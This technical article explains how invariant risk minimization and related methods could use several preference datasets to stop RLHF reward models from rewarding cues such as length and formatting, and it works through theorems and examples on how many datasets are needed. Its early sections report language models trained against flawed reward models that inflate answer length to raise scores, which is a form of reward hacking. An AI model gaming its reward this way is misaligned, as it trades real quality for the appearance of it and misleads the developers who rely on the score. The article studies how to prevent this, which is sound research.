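# How many preference datasets, and how different, invariant learning needs to train a reward model

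## What an invariance penalty does with several preference datasets

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for better responses. Chatbot developers rely on reward models because almost anybody can choose the better of two answers, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or AI systems compare responses, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons. They then train a language model to produce responses that score high. Public collections of these comparisons, called preference datasets, differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses, and who judged them.

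Invariant learning methods use the differences between preference datasets to decide which response features to keep. The method should keep a feature if it predicts the judges' choices in the same way in every dataset, and drop it if that relation changes from one dataset to the next. A relation that changes is probably an accident of data collection.

### From comparisons to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge has marked as better. The better one is the *chosen* response and the other is the *rejected* one. To turn pairs into scores, most developers use a model of paired comparison that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each response has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each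 strength is e raised to the power of a reward r, this becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. Only the difference counts: add 5 to every reward and no probability moves. The reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one is the *margin*. A margin of 0 amounts to a coin flip, and a margin of 2 means that the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 88%.

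Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, then training it to give the recorded choices high probability. The loss on one pair is log(1 + e^−margin), where the margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. *Pooled training*, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), mixes the pairs from all datasets and minimizes the average loss.

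Pooled training does not track which dataset a pair came from. If one dataset is three times as large as another, it and its quirks count three times as much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns for this reason against reading a pooled score as a neutral "human preference", since the score summarizes whatever rule the sampling scheme, label model and loss function jointly imply.

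### How a taste for long answers gets in

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" as an illustration. One answer covers the heart, the muscles and stress in ten words. Another makes the same three points in about forty, with talk of "muscular fortification" and cortisol levels. In a hypothetical dataset, the longer answer wins 60% of the time because longer answers tend to be more thorough. Length is easier to compute than thoroughness, and a reward model that uses only length can cut its average loss from 0.693 to 0.673 by giving the longer answer a bonus of 0.41. It would then give the padded exercise answer the same bonus, though it makes no extra points.

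Length is a *cue* here, meaning a feature that predicts the label but isn't what the reward should measure. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured five cues (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness) by rewriting answers so that, as far as possible, only the cue changed. They tested four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges, and the verbose rewrite won 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five cues, the correlation between the cue and the preferred answer was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The human figures rest on only 100 pairs per cue, with three judgments each. Still, the controlled rewriting makes this better evidence than a plain correlation between length and reward, because some answers have good reason to be long.

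All four reward models were trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork collection, which pools several preference datasets, so pooling did not remove the cues. Part of the cause is in the labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when exactly one response had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The cause is less clear for length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a standard reward model on the same collection and found a correlation of 0.533 between length and reward on the benchmark RM-Bench, even though it reports that the training data held no explicit preference for length. A method that looks for bias in the labels could therefore miss this one.

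Flaws in a reward model matter more once a language model is trained against it. The usual objective is to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so training can reinforce anything that raises the reward. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B against a public reward model. Its average answer on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. The gain didn't require longer answers, since their own method, which scales the reward down for long answers, reached 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. For the smaller Qwen3-4B on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, ordinary training increased the average length from 737 to 1,993 tokens, while the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

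Collecting more preference pairs with the same bias does not help, because they only make the estimate of that bias more precise. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classifies this kind of error as irreducible for that reason. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) adds that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, so a spurious cue can be indistinguishable from a feature that matters.

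Penalizing one cue by hand can shift the optimization to another that nobody has penalized. This happened when Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Answers got shorter, as intended, but the language model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Invariant learning is appealing because it needs no list of cues in advance.

### Environments and invariant predictors

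*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known version, using pictures of cows as an example. In one country 80% of the cows stand in green pasture, and in another 90% do. A classifier trained on the mixed pictures may learn to recognize grass instead of cows. The change from 80% to 90% shows that grass is an unreliable cue, whereas the shape of a cow predicts "cow" equally well in both countries. Nearly everyone shuffles the pictures together, which hides this difference between the countries.

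An *environment* is a group of training data that the learner treats as one setting. With preference data, the obvious choice is one dataset per environment. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, object that invariant learning methods need groups in which the cues vary, and that the annotations needed to tell these groups apart are hard to get for preference data. Each example already comes with one annotation, the name of its dataset, but grouping by dataset may not separate the cues that matter.

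The formal definition splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final predictor w, which turns the features into an answer. Φ *elicits an invariant predictor* across a set of environments if the same w is the best possible choice on top of Φ in every environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that the average outcome among inputs with the same features is the same in every environment. A reward model is therefore invariant only if, among response pairs with the same features, the first response is preferred equally often in every dataset.

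Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for the most accurate predictor that satisfies this condition. Write Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. The problem is then to

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all possible w̄, for every training environment e.

Without the constraint this is pooled training, with equal weight for each environment. The constraint is expensive, because checking it means solving a separate optimization problem for every environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

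minimize Σₑ { Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · [dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1]² } over Φ.

Φ is now the entire predictor, which for a reward model means the margin it assigns to a pair. The dummy variable w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies every output. The derivative of environment e's loss with respect to w shows whether that loss would fall if all the outputs were scaled slightly up or down. If the derivative is zero, the outputs have the right scale for that environment. The penalty weight λ sets how much a wrong scale counts relative to ordinary accuracy, and λ = 0 is the same as pooled training.

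If a length bonus is too large for the judges of one dataset and too small for those of another, the derivatives are nonzero and the penalty is positive. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single multiplier is enough to monitor invariance for linear predictors. They offer no such guarantee for anything as nonlinear as a language model, and *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) later constructed a nonlinear predictor that uses unstable features while its penalty stays within a bound.

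### An example with two variables

Arjovsky and colleagues give a regression small enough to work through by hand. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y in turn causes X₂:

- X₁ is random noise with variance v.
- Y is X₁ plus fresh noise with variance v.
- X₂ is Y plus fresh noise with variance 1.

The task is to predict Y. There are two training environments, one with v = 10 and the other with v = 20. Least squares gives these coefficients:

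| Predict Y from | Coefficients | v = 10 | v = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | v/(v + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/(v + 1) and v/(v + 1) | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause has a coefficient that stays the same across data sources. X₂ is analogous to the length cue, because it correlates strongly with the answer, but how strongly depends on the data source.

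The paper gives only the coefficients, but the errors can be calculated from its set-up. Pooled training on equal amounts of data from both environments puts a weight of 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂. The mean squared error of this pooled rule on the training data is 0.94, against 15 for the rule that uses X₁ alone, so the wrong rule has the smaller error by a factor of sixteen. If X₂ is then fixed at one million in a new environment, an intervention that Arjovsky and colleagues explicitly allow, the pooled rule's squared error rises to nearly 10¹², while the X₁ rule is unaffected.

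The penalty exposes the fault in the pooled rule without data from the new environment. The pooled rule's outputs are slightly too large at v = 10, where the derivative is +0.59, and slightly too small at v = 20, where it is −0.59. These derivatives cancel when added, which is why pooled training arrives at this rule, but the penalty squares them first, so they don't cancel. Any linear rule can be written as a·X₁ + b·(X₂ − X₁), and its derivative is zero only when v·[a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] = b². This equation can hold for two different values of v only if b is zero, which leaves the X₁ rule and the useless rule that always predicts zero. The ordinary loss eliminates the useless one.

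### When the datasets lean the same way

That example depends on v being different in the two environments. Suppose instead that the judges behind three or four public preference datasets all liked long answers about equally. Then one length bonus is the right size for every dataset, all the derivatives are near zero, and so is the penalty. Invariant training would probably return the pooled reward model and use more compute to do it. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random subsets of one large dataset provide no diversity, because both follow the same distribution. For length, four datasets with the same tilt may be little better than four random subsets.

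Whether the suspicion holds depends on three things that are easy to run together. One is *identifiability*: whether unlimited data from these sources would single out the invariant features. Another is whether the data actually at hand are enough to show that the sources differ. The last is whether training responds to the difference, given a particular λ. The regression example can be rerun with environments that are more alike, keeping the average v at 15 so that the pooled rule and its error stay the same. These figures, too, are calculations from the set-up and do not appear in the paper:

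| v in the two environments | Would unlimited data single out the X₁ rule? | Examples needed per environment to see the difference | λ above which the X₁ rule beats the pooled rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | Yes | about 270 | about 41 |
| 14 and 16 | Yes | about 7,600 | 1,024 |
| 15 and 15 | No | No number is enough | None |

"See the difference" means here that the two coefficients on X₂, in the regression on both variables, lie two standard errors apart.

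Identifiability in this example requires only that v differ between environments, so values of 14 and 16 suffice, as do 10 and 20. But the amount of data needed rises steeply as the environments become more similar. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) expresses a similar dependence through a parameter κ, the smallest gap between any candidate predictor's penalty and the tolerance used to decide what counts as invariant. Its guarantee that a finite sample picks out the same invariant predictors as unlimited data requires κ to be greater than zero.

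The penalty's effect on training also weakens fast as the environments become more similar, because the penalty squares the derivative. A difference one fifth as large leaves a penalty one twenty-fifth as large. A practitioner who tries λ = 100 with environments at 14 and 16 would still find the pooled rule ahead of the X₁ rule, and might wrongly conclude that the sources carry no information, when the penalty was too weak for that information to matter.

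Real preference data are likely to be harder than this example, which has one cue and two environments. Bharadwaj and colleagues documented five cues in one collection, and in the linear theory the number of environments required grows with the number of dimensions in which cues can mislead.

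## Counting the sources that the linear theory asks for

Two theorems, both for linear models, give very different answers to how many environments invariant learning needs. In the theorem Arjovsky and colleagues proved in 2019, the number grows with the size of the input and runs into the thousands for a typical reward model. Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved another a year later in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, where the number depends on how many cues there are and may be below ten. Neither theorem helps with a single environment, because the definition of invariance then reduces to ordinary minimization of the training loss, as *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) points out.

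### Counting by the size of the input

Theorem 9 of the 2019 paper concerns an outcome Y that depends linearly on some hidden variables Z₁, plus noise. Other hidden variables, Z₂, may be correlated with that noise in any way, so using them improves predictions of Y in the training data but can worsen them elsewhere. The learner has access only to X, a list of d numbers that mixes Z₁ and Z₂ linearly. It learns a representation Φ, a matrix of rank r that keeps r independent directions of X and discards the other d − r.

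Suppose that more than

d − r + d/r

training environments lie in *linear general position*. Then any predictor on top of Φ that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.

General position excludes environments that repeat one another. At any wrong predictor, each environment has a gradient, a vector of d numbers showing how the weights should change to fit that environment better. Two similar environments have nearly the same gradient, so the second adds little. The environments are in linear general position of degree r if, for every wrong predictor, their gradients span more than d − r dimensions.

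With that definition, the proof is short. A predictor on top of Φ is optimal in an environment only if Φ discards that environment's correction entirely. Otherwise, adjusting the predictor along the part that Φ keeps would lower the loss. A predictor is therefore invariant only if Φ discards every environment's correction. But Φ discards only d − r dimensions, and the corrections for a wrong predictor span more than that, so only the right predictor can be invariant.

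Now put in d = 4,096, the width of the last layer in Qwen3-8B and in many other language models of about that size:

| Rank r of Φ | d − r + d/r | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,191 | 8,192 |
| 2,048 | 2,050 | 2,051 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 2 |

The last row is no bargain, because a Φ of full rank discards nothing and so cannot remove a cue.

The r = 1 row doesn't necessarily apply to a reward model, even though the model outputs one number. Arjovsky and colleagues also show that the same linear predictor can come from representations of several ranks, and a high-rank representation, where one exists, needs far fewer environments. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues object that no result connects the rank of Φ to the training objective, so training isn't guaranteed to produce a high rank.

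The theorem proves that these numbers are sufficient, not that they are necessary, and Arjovsky and colleagues call its requirement pessimistic. They also prove that, given enough environments, the exceptions to general position have measure zero, so covariance matrices picked at random would almost never be exceptions. Public preference datasets aren't picked at random, though, and a shared bias toward length may put them very close to an exception.

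### Counting by the number of cues

Rosenfeld and colleagues use a more specific model. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two groups of hidden features:

- invariant features z_c, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every environment;
- cues z_e, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², both of which may change with the environment.

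There are d_c invariant features and d_e cues. The learner observes a reversible linear mixture of them all and has unlimited data from each of E environments. Theorem 5.1 then has two parts:

- If E > d_e, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint, and on which the best classifier isn't simply zero, ignores the cues. This requires mild conditions on the means and variances.
- If E ≤ d_e and the cue means of the environments are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some representation satisfies the constraint, uses the cues, and has a lower loss than the best predictor without cues.

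So the best cue-free predictor is the optimum of the IRM problem if and only if E > d_e. This condition no longer depends on the width of the input. If the five cues that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured were the only ones, a reward model would need six sources. Four datasets could handle three cues, and three datasets could handle two.

For a problem with three invariant features and six cues, mixed into nine inputs, the 2019 formula at r = 3 gives 9 and so requires ten environments, while the 2020 theorem requires seven. The gap becomes very large when the input has many dimensions but few cues, which is one reason Rosenfeld and colleagues call their bound substantially stronger. They also prove that too few environments lead to failure, which the earlier paper did not.

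### How cues that vary combine into one that doesn't

Two sources can fail to expose two cues, even when both cues visibly change between them, because a weighted sum of the cues can have the same relation to the label in every source. The proof constructs such a sum, called a *composite cue*.

1. Look for weights p, one per cue and with total length 1, such that p·μ_e = σ_e²·m in every environment, for some fixed number m. This is one linear equation per environment with d_e weights to choose, and it has a solution whenever E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent. Of the possible solutions, take the one with the largest m.
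2. Use p·z_e as a single new feature. Given the label, its mean is y·σ_e²·m and its variance is σ_e².
3. To separate two normal distributions with means +a and −a and variance s², the best logistic coefficient is 2a/s². For the composite this is 2m, and the environment has dropped out of the formula.
4. A predictor that uses z_c together with the composite therefore has the same best classifier in every environment. It satisfies the constraint exactly, and because it has strictly more information than z_c alone, its training loss is lower.

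The penalty on this predictor is zero, so the composite would remain the better solution even if a practitioner raised λ from 10 to 10 million.

A predictor that uses only cues can make fewer errors than the best predictor without cues. By Theorem 5.3, this happens in any training environment where the composite is stronger than all the invariant features combined, where a feature's strength is its mean divided by its standard deviation. (The theorem has a further condition about unequal class sizes, which doesn't apply when the two labels are equally common.) The cues-only predictor also satisfies the IRM constraint. It isn't the optimum, since adding z_c would lower the loss further, but it shows that a predictor can be invariant across the training data without using any of the invariant features.

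Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated how often this happens, drawing the cue means at random. With unit variances, the composite's strength was close to √(d_e − E), while that of the invariant features was roughly √d_c. The cues-only predictor outperforms the invariant one until E reaches about d_e − d_c. With 100 cue dimensions and 10 invariant ones, that would be around 90 environments.

They also tested the threshold by training. Their data had three invariant features, which allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, and six cues, which allowed 99.8% as long as the test data resembled the training data. For the hard test they reversed the sign of every cue mean. With up to six environments, IRM did about as badly as pooled training. With seven or more, it did far better and came close to the best invariant predictor. In a few runs it succeeded with only six, and the authors guess that the bad solution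 is then a single point that the optimizer can easily miss. The results match the theory well, but training often collapsed to the pooled solution unless λ and the learning rate were carefully tuned, so the authors looked for one setting that worked in all five runs.

### Why preference pairs fit the model

In this model, the cue means are +μ_e for one label and −μ_e for the other. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose this symmetry to simplify the algebra and say that their proofs don't depend on it. It holds automatically for preference data.

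For a pair of responses A and B, the label y is +1 if the judge prefers A and −1 if the judge prefers B. The features of the pair are differences, such as the length of A minus the length of B. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of every difference and of the label, but not which response the judge prefers. If developers list the responses in random order, each label has probability one half, and the distribution of differences under y = −1 is a mirror image of the distribution under y = +1, with the opposite mean and the same spread. A linear reward model also fits this symmetry, because its margin is a weighted sum of the differences with no constant term.

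The rest of the model is an approximation. It assumes that cues are normally distributed, but differences in length are not. It also treats cues and invariant features as independent once the label is known, but longer answers do tend to be more thorough. Finally, it assumes that the reward model is a linear function of fixed features. Training usually updates the whole language model, and the same paper's nonlinear theorem is much less encouraging.

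### Two sources and two cues

Suppose the cues are length and formatting, measured so that each has variance 1 within either label. A cue effect of 0.5 then means that the chosen response exceeds the rejected one by half a standard deviation on average. For length, this means the chosen response is longer 69% of the time. Let one source have effects of 0.5 for length and 0.3 for formatting, written (0.5, 0.3), and another have (0.4, 0.5). The judges in the second source care less about length and more about formatting, so both effects differ between the sources.

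A mixture of two parts length and one part formatting has an effect of 2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3 in the first source and 2 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 in the second. Dividing by √5, so that the mixture also has variance 1, gives an effect of 0.581 in both. The best mixture for each source would have an effect of 0.583 in the first and 0.640 in the second. The two-to-one mixture picks the chosen response 72% of the time in both sources, while the best mixtures would pick it 72% and 74% of the time. The two-to-one mixture therefore keeps almost all of the bias, but its penalty is zero because its effect is the same in both sources.

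Invariant training makes the reward model here rely less on formatting but more on length, which nobody would want. Pooled training on equal amounts of both sources gives a weight of about 0.90 to length and 0.80 to formatting, per standard deviation of difference. The best predictor that satisfies the constraint has weights of 1.04 and 0.52. A developer who checked only formatting would conclude that the method worked.

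A third source can remove the composite, but only if the composite has a different effect there. Each source is a point on a graph with its length effect on one axis and its formatting effect on the other. The first two sources define a straight line, and the composite has an effect of 0.581 at every point on that line, so the third source has to lie off it.

| Third source (length, formatting) | Effect of the composite there | Cue strength that survives | Largest gap on one cue | Smallest eigenvalue |
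|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.581 | 0.2 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.581 | 0.581 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.604 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.268 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.070 |

The source at (0.3, 0.7) looks like the most valuable addition, because its judges differ most from the others on formatting. It lies on the line and contributes nothing. The source at (0.45, 0.45) is almost an average of the first two, yet with unlimited data it is enough. (The eigenvalue in the last column measures how clearly the sources expose their least visible difference, as explained below.)

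### The distance rule

The example generalizes to the following rule, which is derived here from the Gaussian model with equal variances and does not appear in the paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues.

*The cue strength that survives invariant training is the distance from the origin to the flat surface through the sources' effect vectors.*

Mathematicians call that surface the affine hull. For two points it is a line, for three points it is generally a plane, and for E points it is a flat surface with at most E − 1 dimensions that extends without limit in each.

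The rule follows from writing down the condition that one classifier is best on top of a representation in source a, doing the same for source b, and subtracting. When the variances are equal, everything cancels except the difference between the two effect vectors, which the representation has to map to zero. It must therefore discard every direction along which two sources differ, and these are the directions that lie within the surface. It can keep the directions perpendicular to the surface, along which all the sources have the same effect. That common effect is the perpendicular distance from the origin to the surface. The point on the surface nearest the origin also determines the composition of the surviving bias. In the example, that point is (0.52, 0.26), and the weights of 1.04 and 0.52 are twice its coordinates.

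This reproduces the count in Theorem 5.1. The surface must fill the whole space of cues to guarantee that every cue is removed, which takes d_e + 1 points that don't all lie in a lower-dimensional surface. With fewer points, the surface can still pass through the origin, but only if the effects line up in a particular way. Sources at (0.5, 0.3) and (0.25, 0.15) line up this way because the second has exactly half the bias of the first on both cues. The two cues then behave as a single cue, so two sources are enough to remove them.

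The rule also covers the case in which all sources share a bias. Three datasets at (0.5, 0.1), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.6) are enough in number for two cues, but the points lie on a line 0.5 from the origin, so invariant learning removes the formatting bias and leaves all of the length bias.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a closely related condition and also addresses how much data is needed. Zhou and colleagues take the difference between each pair of sources' effect vectors, multiply it by its own transpose, and sum the results over all pairs. The smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is zero exactly when there is a direction along which the sources don't differ, and small when they barely differ along one. In the table, the sources at (0.45, 0.45) and (0.2, 0.2) both leave a surviving strength of zero, but their smallest eigenvalues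 differ by a factor of more than 70. A developer with finite data should much prefer the source at (0.2, 0.2). Zhou and colleagues also warn against relying on the largest gap on any single cue, because a large gap may leave some directions almost untouched. The source at (0.3, 0.7) is an example.

They argue more broadly that a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones, with the amount of data needed inversely proportional to the square of the separation between environments. They also prove that in some constructed problems, no fast algorithm can find the invariant direction, even though two environments identify it and an exhaustive search finds it. That result depends on an unproven hardness assumption and describes worst cases, so we can infer little from it about any particular set of preference data.

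The requirement rises slightly when variances differ between sources. The proof of Theorem 5.1 needs a certain ratio, computed from the environments' variances and the linear relations among their means, to take at least two different values. With exactly d_e + 1 environments whose means span the space of cues, there is only one such relation, so the ratio has only one value and the proof fails. If the variances are equal, the subtraction above completes the proof. If they differ, the conclusion can be false, as a calculation from the model shows. Suppose there is one invariant feature with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and one cue with mean 1 and variance 3 in the first source and mean 0.5 and variance 1 in the second. The predictor 1.21·z_c + 0.5·z_e has the right scale in both sources, so its penalty is zero. Its accuracy is 77% in the first source and 74% in the second, compared with 69% for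 the invariant feature alone. Adding one more environment generally prevents this, so d_e + 2 is the safer number to plan for if a cue's variance differs between datasets.

When the environments leave more than one invariant predictor, the simpler one is not always right. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives synthetic examples with two features in which two environments leave two invariant predictors, one using only the first feature and one using both. The method's posterior distribution then has two peaks. A third environment leaves only one predictor. In one example it uses only the first feature, but in another it uses both, so dropping the second feature because it was in doubt would have been a mistake.

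### Why two environments were enough for Colored MNIST

The experiments that made IRM well known used two or three environments, far below the 2019 count, partly because the cues in them could vary in only a few independent ways.

Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues tinted red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The experimenters flipped the label of 25% of the images at random, so no predictor based on shape can be right more than 75% of the time. They then chose the color to agree with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment it agreed in only 10%. The means over ten runs were:

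| Predictor | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

Color is one cue, so d_e = 1 and two environments exceed it. For the distance rule, if the colors are coded as +1 and −1, the color effects are 0.6 and 0.8. These are two different points on a line, and the line through them is the entire space, including the origin. No composite is possible because there is no other cue to combine with color. If the experimenters had added a second cue with its own pattern of agreement, such as a border around the digit, the same argument suggests that two environments would not have been enough.

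The result took a lot of tuning. According to *Fishr* (2021), the settings came from a random search over 50 trials. They included a penalty weight of about 91,257, which took effect after 190 warm-up steps in a run of 501 epochs.

Colored MNIST also doesn't strictly satisfy either theorem. Its colors are binary, not normally distributed. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that Theorem 9 doesn't cover it either, because randomly flipping a label isn't the same as adding independent noise. They reduced the problem to one bit for the digit's class and one for the color, then solved it exactly. For the original noise levels, the scalar form of IRM that underlies the IRMv1 penalty does find the predictor that uses only the digit.

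With different noise levels, two environments were not enough for invariant training to succeed, even with only one spurious cue. Kamath and colleagues let the digit disagree with the label 10% of the time and let the color disagree 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. On a test environment where the color disagreed 90% of the time, the scalar form of IRM had a squared loss of 0.38, which was worse than both pooled training without IRM (0.28) and the digit-only predictor (0.18).

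By symmetry, a predictor here has two free numbers, its output when the digit and color agree and its output when they conflict. The scalar constraint gives the equation of an ellipse for each environment, and two ellipses can cross at up to four points. One crossing is the predictor that always outputs zero, and another is the digit-only predictor, with outputs of 0.8 and 0.8. These noise levels also produce a crossing at 0.956 and 0.294 that doesn't exist at the original ones. This predictor uses the color and has a lower training loss. Adding environments of the same kind would not remove it, and Kamath and colleagues prove that the failure persists even with infinitely many. All these predictors choose the same label for every image and differ only in confidence. That difference matters for a reward model because the margin measures confidence, and the language model trains against the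 margin.

Arjovsky and colleagues' other experiment was a regression that extended the two-variable example to ten causes and ten effects of the outcome. They used three environments, with noise scales of 0.2, 2 and 5, and drew 1,000 samples from each. They ran eight versions, which varied the noise, mixed up the inputs or added a hidden common cause. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than pooled training in all eight, and in most by orders of magnitude. The formula in Theorem 9 would have required 13 environments for 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10.

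In the simpler versions, the calculation from the two-variable example carries over and explains the difference. With ten effects, the derivative can be zero at two noise levels only if the squared weights on those effects add up to zero. Every weight must then be zero, so two environments are enough to remove all ten misleading variables. This works because a single number, the noise level, controls how the environments differ. The argument doesn't carry over to length and formatting if judges' preferences about one can change without the other.

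Experimenters usually choose how much the cues vary. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), for example, tests IRM on text classification with training sets built to differ in cue strength. But IRM can fail even when the variation is deliberate. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used digits with two possible colors per label, in proportions of 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other, and IRM did no better than pooled training. If the two labels had no colors in common, this would be because the color revealed the label in both environments, whatever the proportions.

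## When fewer sources are enough and when more are needed

The requirement E > d_e applies to IRM, which checks only whether one final predictor suits every source. Methods that also compare how the features are distributed get more information from each source, and one of them needs only two sources for any number of cues. However, these methods rely on a stronger assumption about what stays the same between sources, which preference data probably violate. For nonlinear models, however many sources are used, IRM is not guaranteed to succeed.

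### Comparing averages and spreads

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, keep the Gaussian model behind the E > d_e theorem but replace the penalty with linear algebra. On preference pairs, their algorithm ISR-Mean would work like this:

1. In each source, average the feature differences between the chosen and the rejected response. This gives one vector per source.
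2. Find the directions along which these vectors differ from source to source.
3. Discard those directions and run pooled training on what is left.

ISR-Mean needs d_e + 1 sources. Unlike IRM, it needs no condition on the variances, so it doesn't need the extra source that IRM may require when a cue's variance differs. Its calculation also can't get stuck in a bad solution, whereas IRM training can. In simulations with five cues and 10,000 examples per environment, ISR-Mean matched the best cue-free predictor once it had six environments, while IRM needed more.

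A second algorithm, ISR-Cov, needs only two sources. It subtracts the covariance matrix of one source from that of the other, using examples with the same label. The invariant features have the same covariance in both sources, so they cancel and only cues remain. This works if the cues' variance differs between the sources. In the Gaussian model all cues in a source share one variance, but the method doesn't require this. The subtraction exposes every cue as long as no combination of cues cancels out entirely. When data is limited and the variances are similar, noise can hide the difference, so the paper also gives a version that combines several pairs of sources.

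The experimenters tested ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov on the features of trained neural networks. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a cue for the species, pooled training reached 62.9% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. ISR-Mean raised this to 76.1% and ISR-Cov to 82.5%. But the experimenters had sorted the photographs by background so that each environment contained one value of the cue, and preference datasets don't come sorted by cue.

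The more serious obstacle is that both algorithms require the invariant features to have the same distribution, given the label, in every source. IRM requires only that the same features lead to the same choices. Suppose the judges of two datasets follow the same rule, choosing A over B with a probability equal to the logistic function of the difference in quality. The quality differences are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first dataset and 2 in the second, where the responses come from less evenly matched models. Under these assumptions, the chosen response is better by an average of 0.41 in the first dataset and 1.21 in the second. IRM would keep quality, because its coefficient is 1 in both. ISR-Mean would discard it because the averages differ, and ISR-Cov would because the spreads differ. Public preference datasets use responses from different models, so this is probably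 common.

Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, extend ISR-Mean to tasks with k classes and reduce the number of sources required to about d_e/k + 1. With six cues and two classes, that would be four sources instead of seven. Preference data can't benefit from this, even though they have two labels, because the labels mirror each other. The averages for the second label are those for the first with the sign changed, so they add no information.

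### Removing cues in rounds

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that needs a number of sources that grows only with the logarithm of the number of cues. The algorithm divides the sources into groups and uses a new group in each round. It looks for the largest set of feature directions whose covariance, given the label, is the same in every source of the group, and drops the rest. Some combinations of cues will match within a group by coincidence, but they are unlikely to match again in a new group that wasn't used to choose them. With high probability, each round removes at least half of the remaining cue directions, so 1,024 cues take about ten rounds.

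This result assumes that the covariance of the cues in each source is the sum of an arbitrary matrix and a random one, which is drawn independently for each source and disturbs every direction. Chen and colleagues prove that IRM can still fail with d_e or fewer sources under the same assumption, so fewer sources are enough because of the algorithm, not because the data is easier.

With only three or four preference datasets, the logarithmic count barely reduces the number needed, because the proof uses three sources to remove the last two cues and IRM also needs three for two cues. The count also leaves out constants and further logarithmic factors, and the guarantee holds with a probability that approaches one only as the number of cues grows. A developer would have to know the number of invariant dimensions in advance. Public datasets are also unlikely to vary independently in every direction,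 since preferences for lists and for length may well rise and fall together.

In simulations with three invariant features, 32 cues and between three and 15 environments, the algorithm had the highest test accuracy of the methods tried. Chen and colleagues expected the matching stage to lose the features that predict the label when used with neural networks, because it doesn't use the label to decide which features are informative. For neural networks, they therefore tested a looser variant that matches features at several layers while training the classifier. They also mention an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments under the same assumption, but they call it extremely brittle.

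### Choosing among measured variables

Fewer sources can also be enough if a developer has measured the relevant variables and only has to choose among them. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) describes a method that collects every model whose predictive accuracy is the same across experimental settings. The causal model is in this collection with high probability, which gives valid confidence intervals for the effect of each variable. The intervals are valid even with few sources. If the sources are identical, the collection includes every model, even those that omit a given cue, so the interval for that cue's effect includes zero. A developer with uninformative datasets would therefore get a wide interval rather than a wrong answer.

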